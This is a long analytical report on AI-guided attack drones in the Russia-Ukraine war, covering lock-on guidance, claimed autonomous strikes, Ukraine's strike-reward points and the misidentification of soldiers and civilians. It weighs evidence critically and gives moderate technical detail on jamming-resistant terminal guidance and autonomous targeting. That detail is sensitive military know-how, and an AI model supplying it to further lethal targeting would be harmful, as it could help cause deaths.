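These times change if the target is moving. If the truck drives away at 60 km/h, the drone gains on it at only 40 km/h and needs 90 seconds to close the same kilometre. The truck travels 1.5 km in that time, perhaps from an empty road into a village. If the truck drives towards the drone, they meet after about 23 seconds. ZIR's software can fly a drone for up to 3 km after lock-on, which would be enough for the 90-second chase.

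Lock-on is better than artillery in one respect, because the drone follows a moving truck instead of hitting where it used to be. But a pilot who locks on at 1 km and then loses the link misses the close view of the target that an ordinary FPV pilot gets just before impact.

### What the pilot can make out at a kilometre

At 1 km, a pilot will often be able to tell that something is a vehicle but not whose it is. The detail visible depends on the camera. With a digital camera that is 1,280 pixels wide and zoomed in to a 30-degree view, for example, each pixel covers about 40 centimetres at that distance. A 7-metre truck is about 17 pixels long, and a standing person is about four pixels tall and one wide. The pilot could probably recognise the truck as a truck, but a red cross on its side might be a dot or two, and a rifle would be invisible.

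Many FPV drones have worse cameras than that. CSIS found that analogue video was still common because it is cheap and reliable, despite its poor resolution. On a camera with 700 pixels across a 100-degree view, the truck would be two pixels long.

A speaker quoted in Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора* (2026) ("Found it, hit it. No operator any more") is delighted that the AI can detect a target from a kilometre away and mark it with a small square, even when the pilot may not see it. This is a great advantage for a pilot trying to hit something. But a pilot who can't see the target can't confirm it from the drone's video, so approving the square means accepting the software's identification.

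The pilot's approval could still be a real check if the pilot has independent information, such as a reconnaissance drone's view. The pilot then needs the square only to match the object on the screen to one that somebody has already identified. The pilot may still confuse two trucks parked 30 metres apart, but matching is much easier than identifying an unknown vehicle from 17 pixels.

Locking on from farther away therefore makes the target harder to check. At 1 km, a target appears less than a third as long and wide on the screen as it does at 300 metres. With the digital camera in the example, a person at 300 metres would be about 13 pixels tall, enough to show posture and perhaps a large bag. A pilot with a good link could wait until the drone is closer before locking on, but waiting risks losing the link to jamming.

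### What the success rates count

Bondar's study for CSIS found that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The study says this makes drones three to four times more likely to succeed, but that matches only the low end of the increase these figures imply. A rise from 20% to 70% is a factor of 3.5, and a rise from 10% to 80% is a factor of eight.

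The success rate without lock-on also depends on the pilot's skill. Operators told CSIS that missions with cheap FPV drones usually succeed 10 to 15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50% of the time. Lock-on would multiply the skilled pilots' success rate by 1.4 to 2.7. The technology probably helps inexperienced pilots most, which suits an army that is short of people.

These estimates come from interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell the modules. They don't come from a trial comparing similar crews and targets with and without the software. Crews may also save modules for targets that suit them, such as a truck in the open. Still, the change is large enough that some of it is probably real, since a drone that no longer needs its radio link should survive a jammer that would have defeated it before.

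Success in this sense means reaching the target or landing within what operators call a "reasonable radius" of it, so a drone that hits the wrong truck still counts as a success. Suppose a unit sends 100 drones at 100 different targets, five of which it has misidentified. At a 15% success rate, it will on average hit fewer than one of the five. At 75%, it will hit almost four. Mistakes still make up 5% of its hits, but the old drones would have missed most of the people the unit wrongly targeted.

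The protection was weaker if the unit kept sending drones until it had hit every target. CSIS found that hitting a target used to take eight or nine drones and now often takes one or two. Each extra drone carried a camera, so a pilot on the fifth attempt might have noticed something missed on the first four. Fewer flights waste fewer drones and are safer for the crews, but they also give people fewer chances to look at the target.

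### Ukrainian systems in 2026

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million it produced that year. By August 2026 more than 200 Ukrainian companies were developing or making drones that use AI, and soldiers could choose from 46 such products on Brave1 Market, a state online marketplace, according to ForUA (2026). The products include recognition modules and terminal guidance. The defence ministry wants machine vision and AI on every drone at the front.

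Ukraine claims that strikes involving AI increased tenfold in 2026, according to InternetUA's summary (2026) of a September Financial Times report. The summary gives no baseline, and "involving AI" could cover both a drone that selected a truck by itself and one that a pilot guided to within 300 metres of the truck before the software took over.

The Fourth Law told CSIS that lock-on was the first of five steps towards full autonomy. The second was to let software release a bomb and then return control to the pilot, so that the drone could come home. The remaining steps were automatic targeting, navigation without GPS, and automatic take-off and landing, in that order. When CSIS visited, the bombing and targeting functions were still being tested. The company hoped that a pilot would eventually only have to launch a drone and mark a point on a map. *How AI drones are influencing the course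 of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the company had its own drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, which an operator flew at a test site in central Ukraine. President Volodymyr Zelensky has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of another New York Times article, names the Bumblebee among drones that resist jamming and complete the attack themselves. The 422nd Regiment's Hornet has a longer range. InternetUA (2026) reported in June that experts credit the Hornet and similar advances with letting Ukraine hit Russian forces more precisely and further behind the front. The Hornet's satellite link may let its pilot watch much more of the attack than an FPV pilot could in a jammed valley.

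More important for review, some crews now approve a type of target in advance. The Financial Times found that Ukrainian drones can recognise dozens of categories of military object, and that an operator sets the parameters before launch. Suppose the operator selects "tank" and one square kilometre of forest. Unless a pilot later confirms the particular tank on video, people have approved only a category and an area. There is then no human in the loop in the sense used so far, even though a person made careful decisions before the launch.

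Approving an area for attack could be reasonable in some places. A tank in a forest would be military, and a unit may have watched the forest for weeks. The same method would be much more dangerous if the drone were looking for trucks on a stretch of highway, where some could be civilian.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, makes the same distinction. Until recently, both armies had used machine vision on a large scale only after an operator had chosen the target. Fully autonomous systems attack without an operator making that choice. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, says Ukraine is testing some of these systems in Crimea. The ministry's published policy, however, leaves the final decision on each target to a person. Nobody had reported any deaths from the tests by August 2026.

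### Ten drones near Bakhmut

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, has described an earlier test in which nobody chose the individual targets. He spoke to New Scientist at a Ukrainian embassy press event, and the magazine published his account on 10 June 2026 under the title *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*.

By Kokhanovskyy's account, Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier. The crew had switched the drones to a "Terminator Mode", in which they searched for targets and attacked without any further human decision once they entered a set area. "There is no connection to the drone at all, you cannot see the video," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). He added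 that the drones would kill everything they saw.

The Ukrainians had no video of the attack, so they had to inspect the area afterwards with piloted drones. They concluded that the ten attack drones had killed or destroyed "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Kokhanovskyy described a single trial, and Ukraine has not introduced the method widely.

If his account is accurate, the drones fit the American military's definition of an autonomous weapon, which selects and engages targets by itself after someone activates it. A person could have reviewed the attack only before launch, when choosing the area and the time. That person could have checked that no Ukrainian soldiers were in the area and that the residents had left, but not whether a particular man was wounded or trying to surrender, because they didn't know which men the drones would find.

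The account rests on one man's word and is hard to assess. Piloted drones found bodies and a wrecked truck, but nobody watched the autonomous drones attack. The area around Bakhmut was under constant fire from artillery and other drones, either of which could have killed the same people. A survey of the area just before the launch would help rule this out, but the published accounts don't mention one.

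The result also sounds less impressive than his summary of it, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." If "a couple" means two, and each target took one drone, then three of the ten drones, or 30%, hit something. That is about what a highly skilled pilot achieves by hand and far below the 70–80% that CSIS gives for lock-on. But the area may have held only three targets, and several drones may have attacked the same truck.

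Even the date of the test is uncertain. InternetUA's retelling also gives "about two years ago", which suggests 2024, but places the test during a Ukrainian counter-offensive. Ukraine's main counter-offensive around Bakhmut was in 2023.

Kokhanovskyy supplies drone technology, so he has an interest in making it sound formidable. But he was admitting to something that many people find abhorrent and that Ukrainian policy doesn't allow, which gives his story some credibility. Other officials at the event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. CSIS concluded in 2025, after dozens of interviews, that full autonomy was not yet on the battlefield. Its interviewers could easily have missed a secret trial with ten drones, and one trial would hardly have changed the general conclusion.

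The speaker who praises the little square describes somebody looking at a screen on which the software marks an object a kilometre away. In Kokhanovskyy's 2024 test, nobody had a screen to look at. Radio Svoboda's headline of October 2026, with its "no operator any more", makes it sound as if that test had become routine, but the phrase probably refers, at least in part, to the final flight after a person has accepted the square. Only a description of the whole attack, including who pressed what and when, would show whether a given Ukrainian unit has gone further.

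### Russian software without a Russian Delta

Russia entered this competition without a full equivalent of Delta. Its units have relied on a mix of army systems, messaging apps and volunteer-built programs such as Glaz and Groza, which pass drone sightings to artillery. The defence ministry has been developing a shared battlefield map called Svod. A drone that picks its own target doesn't need such a map, because nobody has to send it the target.

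*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) identifies training, technology and partnerships as the main drivers of Russia's effort to develop autonomous drones. The work came from both industry and universities. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"; Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, 2026) traces part of it to 2023, when a co-founder of the drone manufacturer Albatros told the Russian defence ministry about talks with Stanislav Ashmanov's team on guidance for FPV drones. Dmitry Gavrilov, a researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, was discussing drone cameras and navigation without GPS in 2022. He was later named on patents for automatically recognising military equipment and guiding aircraft to it.

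A patent is evidence of what an inventor was working on, but many patented devices never reach an army. Some of the technology also predates the current excitement about AI. In the 1980s, American Tomahawk cruise missiles were comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. A drone that navigates this way can reach a programmed location without GPS, but it doesn't have to recognise a target on arrival.

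### The wreckage in Zaporizhzhia

The best physical evidence of Russian drones that select targets comes from Zaporizhzhia, a large city in southern Ukraine. Ukraine says Russia had been testing autonomous drones there since May 2026. On 1 July Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist then advising the defence minister, reported an attack by a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone. He said the drone had a camera and a computer but no antennas. The Russian news site Infox (2026) repeated his report as good news about a Russian weapon. Beskrestnov had seen similar technology before, on a drone called the V2U. DSnews (2026) reported that by 3 July he was describing mass use of the autonomous Molniya in the city.

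On 6 July Molniya drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. One of them killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian drone experts, officers and forensic investigators examined the remains of that drone and of others that had struck the city. Meduza lists what they told the New York Times:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
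- About six drones flew in the group, and none of them was transmitting radio signals.
- Each contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars.
- The computer in the drone that struck the city held images of the terrain, which it could use to stay on course.
- The computer had no encryption, so the experts could read its code and see which kinds of target developers had trained the software to recognise.

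Nvidia doesn't sell this computer in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026).

The investigators concluded from these findings that an operator had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station. The software was supposed to pick out a final target there, such as propane tanks, during the approach. The Insider adds that the drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get round a nearby building and exploded beside the station.

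According to the investigators, a person chose the drone's target, a petrol station in a city, where anyone would expect to find civilians. The software chose only which part of it to hit. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, writes that the drone determined its targets on its own, but this is true, at most, of that last step. Responsibility for sending a bomb to the petrol station doesn't depend on how well the software recognised propane tanks.

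The title's "first" also needs qualifying, since Kokhanovskyy's drones had reportedly killed soldiers two years earlier. The Insider refers more carefully to the first documented deaths of civilians from such a drone.

Wreckage is good evidence of what a drone could do, but much weaker evidence of what it did on a particular flight. The drone had no antenna, so no pilot could have steered it during the attack, and its code for recognising propane tanks means that somebody had prepared it to look for them. But a crew may have switched the recognition off and used only the terrain images. The software may have been on and found nothing, in which case the drone may have flown to its programmed coordinates. It may also have mistaken something else for a tank. Because the drone hit an obstacle first, the place where it exploded doesn't show which of these happened.

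Unlike the other evidence, the missing radio signals concern the flight itself. Together with the missing antennas, they strongly suggest that nobody was controlling the drones at the end. The evidence that the software selected a target is weaker. A log of the software's detections or video stored on the computer could strengthen it, but Meduza's list includes neither.

Ukrainian officials showed reporters two largely intact Molniyas, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module in each, but the published photographs don't include the drone that killed the three people. Ukraine has an obvious interest in presenting Russia as the side that lets machines kill civilians, although the components would be hard to dismiss as evidence.

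Examiners would probably learn less from a crashed Ukrainian drone. CSIS found that Ukrainian developers encrypt their onboard software so that Russia can't copy it. A Russian investigator might identify the camera and the chip but not the list of targets. Even an unencrypted module wouldn't show what the pilot did, which is the most important question. A ZIR kit looks the same after a crash whether the pilot studied the target for a minute, accepted the software's first suggestion or flew by hand the whole way.

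### Kyiv, 2 December 2026

Russia attacked Kyiv and its suburbs with 29 jet-powered drones on 2 December. The attack killed nine people, injured 47, and damaged four apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German embassy, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026).

Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to the president, blamed the scattered pattern on the onboard guidance of the drones, which he identified as Shaheds. Kyiv has one system that jams satellite navigation and another that jams radio control. When the drones lost both links, he said, they relied on their own systems and attacked essentially "anywhere".

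In his explanation, a Shahed that loses its remote guidance normally searches for a target until it runs out of fuel, but on 2 December Russia used another program. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Vlasti.net (2026), the alternative to searching is to strike anywhere. If a drone searching for a power station mistakes a theatre for one, it has made a recognition error. "Selecting a target" overstates what the software does when a drone dives at whatever is below it, because the drone hasn't recognised anything.

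Beskrestnov cited the day's events as evidence, but they would fit other explanations as well as his. A drone could hit an opera house because it had bad coordinates, because air defences had damaged it, or because a planner had sent it there on purpose. Investigators could narrow this down by recovering computers from the Kyiv drones and reading their code, as they did in Zaporizhzhia. More witnesses would also help, since Beskrestnov is the source for much of the public reporting on both cities.

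More attacks followed on 3 December, when one jet drone killed at least four people at a shopping centre in a residential district and another killed a person in an apartment block. Analysts cited by Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, suspect that Russia is flying these raids by day, when the drones are less effective, to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks. Daylight would give a camera better pictures, but the drones have to send those pictures back to Russia, and jamming that cuts off the pilot would probably make that harder too.

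## Strike records and reward points as a check after the attack

Video of a drone attack may show afterwards whether the drone hit the right target. Ukrainian units have a strong reason to save that video because they earn points for confirmed hits under a government programme called Army of Drones Bonus, or e-Points, and exchange the points for drones and other equipment. Brave1, the government's defence technology agency, reviews the videos, so somebody outside the unit looks at the strikes that earn points. Official descriptions suggest that this review mainly establishes whether the hit happened.

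### From the video to the points

BRDO's *The Ministry of Defence launches digital reporting on enemy damage in Army+* (2025) describes how the first 100 units began reporting hits digitally. Soldiers recorded destroyed or damaged objects in Delta, which passed the data to Army+, an app for soldiers. A commander or a subordinate then submitted a report on the previous day's damage. Crews now record their results in Mission Control, Delta's module for drone flights.

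Troops also upload video of their strikes to Delta, where Brave1 specialists verify it (Averre, 2026, *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*). Each claim needs at least two supporting videos. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) describes a pair that the Spartan Brigade submitted after killing a Russian soldier in April 2026. The attack drone's video cut out as the drone reached him, and a surveillance drone's video showed his body motionless in a field.

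A reviewer needs both the attack drone's video and surveillance video, because the attack drone's camera can't film the result and the surveillance video may not show whose drone caused it. Reviewers presumably also check whether another unit has claimed the same hit. For instance, when a rival unit's FPV drone struck the tank that the Nemesis regiment was chasing, both units had video of it.

A confirmed hit means the drone reached its intended target, which may have survived. Since 2022 the National Guard's drone crews have hit more than 316,000 targets and destroyed almost 150,000 of them, or 47%, according to Ukrinform's *Дрони Нацгвардії уразили понад 316 тисяч ворожих цілей із початку вторгнення* (2026) ("National Guard drones have hit over 316,000 enemy targets since the invasion began").

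Units spend their points on Brave1 Market, the state's online store. By spring 2026 about 95% of drone units had joined the programme, according to Censor.NET's *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026). The store had delivered more than 774,000 items by November, on top of what the army supplies centrally. A drone battalion commander quoted in ArmyInform's *There are rewards in E-Points and monetary ones* (2026) said that operators also regularly receive cash for destroyed equipment, though this depends on their unit's command.

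### What a target is worth

The government now classifies the point values. The Washington Post reports a value of 12 points for an infantryman, a figure that Mykhailo Fedorov published in 2025, before he became defence minister. The relative values are easier to follow because officials announce many of the changes. Laichter's *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (2026) reports most of those below. The reward for prisoners comes from Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*, and the one for reconnaissance from Euromaidan Press.

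| When | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Double points for killing or wounding a soldier |
| Autumn 2025 | Ten times as many points for capturing a soldier as for killing one |
| By October 2025 | Incentives for reconnaissance units, which can now report targets more than 20 km from the line of contact |
| March 2026 | Extra points for new ways of using unmanned systems |
| April 2026 | Twice as many points for killing a drone operator as for an infantryman |
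| December 2026 | Five times as many points for hitting a jet-powered drone as for an ordinary Shahed |

If an infantryman is still worth 12 points, a drone operator is worth 24 and a prisoner 120. Crews therefore have a reason to describe a man near an antenna as an operator, and a reviewer may have trouble proving them wrong from two short videos. The reward for prisoners is a better incentive, but an FPV pilot several kilometres away can rarely take anyone prisoner without help.

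The reconnaissance incentive rewards units for finding targets, so a unit may benefit from nominating a target before anyone has decided to strike it. It is unclear whether a scout loses anything by reporting a farmer's truck as a military one.

### What the counts include

In August 2025 the then defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, said that Ukraine used Delta to destroy more than 2,000 targets a day, as Rozouvan reported. Two months later he gave a total of 130,000 targets "destroyed and damaged". That is also a little over 2,000 a day, so the August figure probably included damaged targets too.

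The 2026 figures below come from Averre and from Компьютерное Обозрение's *Щодня у систему DELTA додається понад 6600 уражень за допомогою дронів* (2026) ("More than 6,600 drone hits enter Delta every day").

| Period | Total | Average per day | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | Over 130,000 | About 2,100 | Destroyed and damaged targets, 25% of them personnel |
| January 2026 | 105,798 | 3,400 | Verified drone hits |
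| June 2026 | 200,218 | 6,700 | Verified drone hits |
| October 2026 | 257,264 | 8,300 | Verified drone hits |
| 2026, to 19 November | Over 2 million | About 6,200 | Verified drone hits |

The 2026 counts cover soldiers, vehicles, weapons, shelters and Russian drones that Ukrainian crews bring down. The monthly total rose by 89% from January to June, but the number of soldiers hit fell from 29,572 to 27,072, according to figures in h.ua's *Дрони ЗСУ задепонували або поранили 302 тисячі російських військових* (2026) (roughly, "Ukrainian drones have killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers"). The growth therefore came from other kinds of target.

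Many of those targets were in the air. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defenders have neutralized more than 350,000 enemy UAVs* (2026) reports that about 59,000 fixed-wing and multirotor drones were shot down in August, twice the number of soldiers hit that month. Total hits have therefore grown much faster than strikes on people, where misidentification is most dangerous.

Part of the earlier growth came from new participants. The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* (2025) reports that 400 units were competing by early November 2025, up from 95 in August. When a unit joins, its strikes can start to appear in the programme's statistics even if it is fighting as before.

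Officials often stress that there is video of every hit, which is true partly because they only count hits with video. *Ukraine’s drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, argues that the real Russian toll is therefore higher. He is probably right that some hits go unfilmed. But the count could also be too high in places, because a civilian whom both the crew and the reviewer mistook for a soldier would be counted as a success.

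The counts don't include proposed targets that an officer rejected, and they have no category for mistaken targets. A crew gains nothing by submitting video of a strike it knows hit a civilian van, but it will submit the video if it still believes the van was Russian, so reviewers are more likely to see mistakes that the crew hasn't noticed.

The counts also don't show what software contributed. OECD's *Ukrainian Military AI System DELTA Enables Destruction of Over 130,000 Enemy Targets* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, treats all 130,000 hits as harm caused by an AI system. Delta recorded those hits, but a soldier may have found any of the targets by eye and put it on the map by hand.

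### The reviewers' workload

Fedorov has mentioned a video verification team but has not given its size. Averre refers only to "specialists". Neither describes software that reviews the videos, although a recognition model would be an obvious way to sort them.

If each hit has one video and each video takes one minute to review, June's 6,600 hits a day would require 110 hours of review a day, or about 14 eight-hour shifts. The other rows use October's 8,300 hits a day.

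| Review | Hours per day | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| June: one video per hit, one minute each | 110 | 14 |
| October: one video per hit, one minute each | 138 | 17 |
| October: two videos per hit, one minute each | 277 | 35 |
| October: ten minutes per hit | 1,383 | 173 |
| October: 1 hit in 100, thirty minutes each | 42 | 5 |

A few dozen people could manage the quick review, even with two videos per hit. Spending ten minutes on every hit would take a much larger organisation. But five people working each day could review one hit in a hundred, spending half an hour on each hit. That would be enough to estimate how often crews strike the wrong target, if the reviewers also had the footage from before the attack.

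These estimates leave out rejected claims, which also take time. It would be useful to know what share of claims Brave1 rejects, and why. If it rejected one in five because the video didn't show the claimed target, units would have good reason to submit claims carefully. If it rejected almost none, either the units' reporting is excellent or the reviewers accept almost anything.

October's figures suggest that the review can lag well behind the fighting. According to h.ua, drones killed or wounded 27,829 Russian soldiers from 1 to 25 October. The total for the whole month was more than 41,000, according to Ukrinform's *У жовтні Сили оборони ліквідували майже 24 тисячі російських загарбників* ("In October the Defence Forces killed almost 24,000 Russian invaders"). If both figures cover the same weapons, the count rose by about 13,000 in the last six days, or 2,200 a day. On 22 October, Ukraine's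 General Staff had reported 2,250 Russian losses in one day from all weapons, a record for the war. Drones alone are unlikely to have matched that six days in a row, so reviewers were probably still confirming strikes from earlier in the month.

A review that comes a week later can't stop a crew from repeating a mistake that same night. It could still help if the reviewer told the crew what went wrong, but accounts of the programme describe units receiving points and don't mention such feedback.

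### Whether anyone checks that the target was lawful

Компьютерное Обозрение lists three purposes for recording and confirming hits: counting them, assessing units and rewarding the best teams. *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) adds that verification helps the military scale up methods that work. None of these purposes requires a reviewer to decide whether the attack was lawful.

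A reviewer who sees an ambulance or a child in the video could refuse the points and report the crew. But the descriptions of the review process mention no legal adviser, and no procedure for handling a strike that hit its intended target but should not have been carried out.

The Spartan Brigade's video shows how the two kinds of review differ. The Russian soldier noticed the drone only when it was nearly upon him. He threw his hands above his head and began to run before the video cut out. He may have been trying to surrender or may have raised his hands in fright, though his running makes surrender less likely. A reviewer confirming only a casualty can skip to the body in the second video. Someone checking the attack's legality would have to study the soldier's last moments and find out whether the pilot could see the gesture in time to turn away. The Washington Post, which could not verify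 the videos independently, doesn't report what Brave1's reviewers concluded from them.

Two short videos may also leave out the best evidence that the target was military. If an officer had watched a truck for an hour and seen soldiers load shells into it, the footage of the loading would come from long before the attack. Without that footage, a reviewer could wrongly suspect a crew that had checked the target carefully, or could trust a careless crew because the explosion looked convincing.

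Ukraine also uses verified strike videos to train AI models, so a mistake that a reviewer misses could end up in the training data.

### Whether the points reward haste

Critics can object that the programme encourages units to strike more. "The more you destroy, the more you receive," Brave1's chief executive, Andrii Hrytseniuk, told The Washington Post. A unit that hits more targets gets more drones, which it can use to hit still more. The ministry also publicly ranks units by points, and President of Ukraine (2026) describes the programme as a way to assess how effective drone units are. An officer who correctly rejects ten doubtful targets earns nothing for it, and the unit drops behind its rivals.

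The points could encourage a pilot to attack in a doubtful case. Suppose the pilot is 60% sure that a figure on a track is a Russian soldier, and that reviewers catch every mistake. Attacking earns an average of 7.2 points (60% of the 12-point reward) and refusing earns none. Descriptions of the programme mention no penalty for a wrong strike. An 18-point penalty would make the two choices equal. For attacking to be worthwhile only above 95% certainty, the penalty would have to be 228 points, or 19 times the reward.

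Pilots consider more than points. Most presumably don't want to kill civilians, they can face prosecution if they do, and a drone used on the wrong target can't be used on the right one. The calculation shows only that the points don't discourage a doubtful attack, so restraint has to come from something other than the points.

The programme's defenders also have a good case. Drones are scarce, and without set priorities a crew may waste them on an abandoned truck. Laichter describes the intended advantage as combining priorities set in Kyiv with equipment chosen by the units. The latest change, which gives extra points for shooting down jet-powered Shaheds, follows this logic. In a Facebook post relayed by Ukrinform, the ministry explained that until recently only aircraft could shoot these down effectively. Units now have fast interceptor drones and automated turrets that can do it, and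 the extra points encourage their use.

Units can also earn points without attacking anyone. dev.ua's *The government has expanded the "Drone Army.Bonus" program* reports that the government added supply runs by ground robots to the program, and in October reviewers verified 598 evacuations by these robots.

The demand for proof may also improve the check before a strike. A crew that needs a second video has a reason to keep a surveillance drone over the target, and the officer directing the attack can use that drone's video to identify the target. This helps only if the drone arrives early enough and somebody watches its video before deciding what the target is.

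The totals do not clearly show whether the rewards change what crews attack. Drones killed or wounded about 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025, the month the reward for doing so doubled. The ministry said the October 2026 figure was 1.6 times that of October 2025, which implies about 26,000 for October 2025, a rise of more than 40% in a month. Fedorov credits the points, but units were also still joining the programme, the trees were losing their leaves, and Russia was sending more small groups forward on foot. Hrytseniuk himself said that battlefield conditions had driven the shift towards infantry.

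Even if the points caused the increase, crews may have switched from empty dugouts to soldiers without identifying their targets any less carefully. Showing that crews became careless would require comparing the share of nominations that officers rejected, and the share of strikes that turned out to be wrong, before and after each change in the rewards.

About 300 units joined the programme between August and early November 2025, so the ministry could compare how their decisions changed after joining with any change over the same period in the 95 units already taking part. If the new units began to approve targets faster, reject fewer and make more mistakes, while the others didn't, the critics would have strong evidence. An error rate that stayed the same or fell among the new units would be strong evidence for the defenders.

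Drone operators became worth double the points in April 2026, which allows another test of the records. If the number of casualties recorded as drone operators jumped immediately, while the number recorded as infantrymen fell by about as much, crews had probably changed their labels more than their targets. A slower rise, with video of antennas and control equipment, would suggest that crews had started looking for operators.

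Mission Control may already hold some of the necessary data. Soldiers entered more than 1.8 million mission results in September 2026, according to Ukrinform's *У Mission Control за вересень зафіксували понад 1,8 мільйона виконаних місій* (2026) ("Mission Control logged over 1.8 million completed missions in September"). That is about seven times the number of verified drone hits in October, although the missions also include artillery. If crews had to record why they called off an attack, with "doubt about the target" as one of the choices, the ministry could count refusals as easily as it counts hits. It could not award points for refusals, because crews would then report doubts they never had.

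## Misidentified soldiers and civilians harmed by drones

Ukraine's strike records have no category for hits on the wrong person. Outsiders learn about them from survivors, UN monitors and human rights investigators, and occasionally from soldiers who admit a mistake to a researcher. In any given case, software may have labelled someone wrongly, a shared map may have shown an old or mistaken marker, or a person may have approved the target without checking it properly. In many of the best-documented attacks, however, the pilot apparently hit a civilian deliberately.

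### A Ukrainian soldier labelled as Russian

Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study of Ukraine's autonomous drones, said in a 2025 interview that recognition software had classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian (Nover, *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). This is the clearest software error on record, and it harmed nobody. Bondar said the people who saw the mistake concluded that they couldn't delegate such decisions to a machine. The software can still help classify what it sees, but a person gives the final confirmation. She described this as a safety measure more than an ethical one.

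The software mislabelled the soldier. A person presumably caught the mistake, although the soldier may also have survived because nobody was about to attack him. Bondar didn't name the program or the unit, or explain how anyone noticed. Other units could rely on the same check if an officer saw on Delta's map that a Ukrainian team was in that trench, but not if a friend happened to recognise the man's walk.

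Bondar was relaying what soldiers had told her. She spoke of "cases" but described only one, so there may have been others. Every branch of the military she had talked to distrusted the technology. Developers could already combine a chip that recognises targets with another that flies the drone, which would let the drone find and attack a target alone. She said the armed forces didn't allow this because the number of mistakes and false positives was "still way too high to trust technology", but she gave no figure. The restriction was a shared opinion rather than a regulation, so a unit that disagreed could try full autonomy anyway, as one reportedly had near Bakhmut.

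CSIS reports a false positive rate of 1.6% for Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles. Many radar stations switch on mainly in response to Zvook's alerts. The radar provides an independent check, since a motorbike that sounds like a Shahed won't show up as an aircraft. When one soldier is mistaken for another on camera, there is no such check unless somebody provides one.

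Ukraine's defence ministry could publish a similar rate for video. According to CSIS, the team that develops Avengers, Delta's recognition software, uses a separate set of test images to assess its models for false positives. CSIS gives examples of such images, which show a Russian tank in various colours, under camouflage, in bushes or behind an anti-drone net. These can be used to measure how often a model misses the tank, but measuring false positives requires pictures of other things, such as Ukrainian tanks.

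In November 2026 the American company Vals AI tested 14 general AI models on a simulated battlefield in eastern Ukraine, and the models sometimes marked civilians and medics as military targets, according to Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026). The models known to scan video in Delta are different, because Delta's developers train small models for particular kinds of footage.

### Decoys, similar equipment and surrender

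Both armies put out inflatable tanks and fake artillery positions, which confuse both software and people. CSIS lists decoys among the most pressing problems for automatic target recognition, but also says AI can recognize them as fakes. Both could be true, depending on the sensor. A thermal camera may show that a decoy tank has no warm engine, unless the decoy has a heater inside.

When a crew attacks a decoy, the software has mislabeled the target and the person checking it has missed the error, but the crew usually loses only one drone. Decoys could indirectly protect people, because a crew that has wasted drones on inflatable tanks has a reason to look longer at the next tank. However, a longer look may show that a tank is real without showing whose it is. Both armies use Soviet-designed tanks such as the T-72, and each has captured vehicles from the other, so software could identify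 a tank's type correctly and still get its side wrong.

An up-to-date shared map is often more useful than the picture for telling friend from foe. But if a Ukrainian team moves into an abandoned dugout after dark and nobody updates its position, the outdated map may make an officer more confident in a wrong label than they would have been without it.

A strike can also be wrong when the software identifies the target correctly. A program that sorts people by uniform doesn't distinguish a Russian soldier who can fight from one who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A captured Russian quoted by CSIS said he had seen only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers until he gave himself up. Someone in his position may only be able to surrender to a pilot watching through a camera. The pilot can see raised hands and turn the drone away, unless the link is lost after the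 drone locks on.

If the pilot in the Spartan Brigade's attack believed the Russian soldier's raised hands meant surrender and had time to turn away, the failure was the pilot's decision to continue, and neither software nor the map contributed to it.

### Civilians in Kherson

The largest body of evidence on drones and civilians concerns Russian attacks in and around Kherson, a city in southern Ukraine. Ukrainian forces recaptured it in November 2022, and Russian forces have held the opposite bank of the Dnipro River since. Russian pilots don't use Delta, and they flew most of the drones in these cases by hand with live video. The attacks therefore show how well a person's approval protects civilians when that person can see the target clearly.

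Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) documents at least 45 strikes in two riverside areas that appeared to target civilians or civilian objects deliberately. Researchers interviewed 59 people, 36 of whom had survived or witnessed attacks, and analysed 83 videos from Telegram channels linked to the Russian military. In eight cases, they matched a witness's account with video that the attackers' side had published. This is unusually strong evidence because the two sources had no reason to agree.

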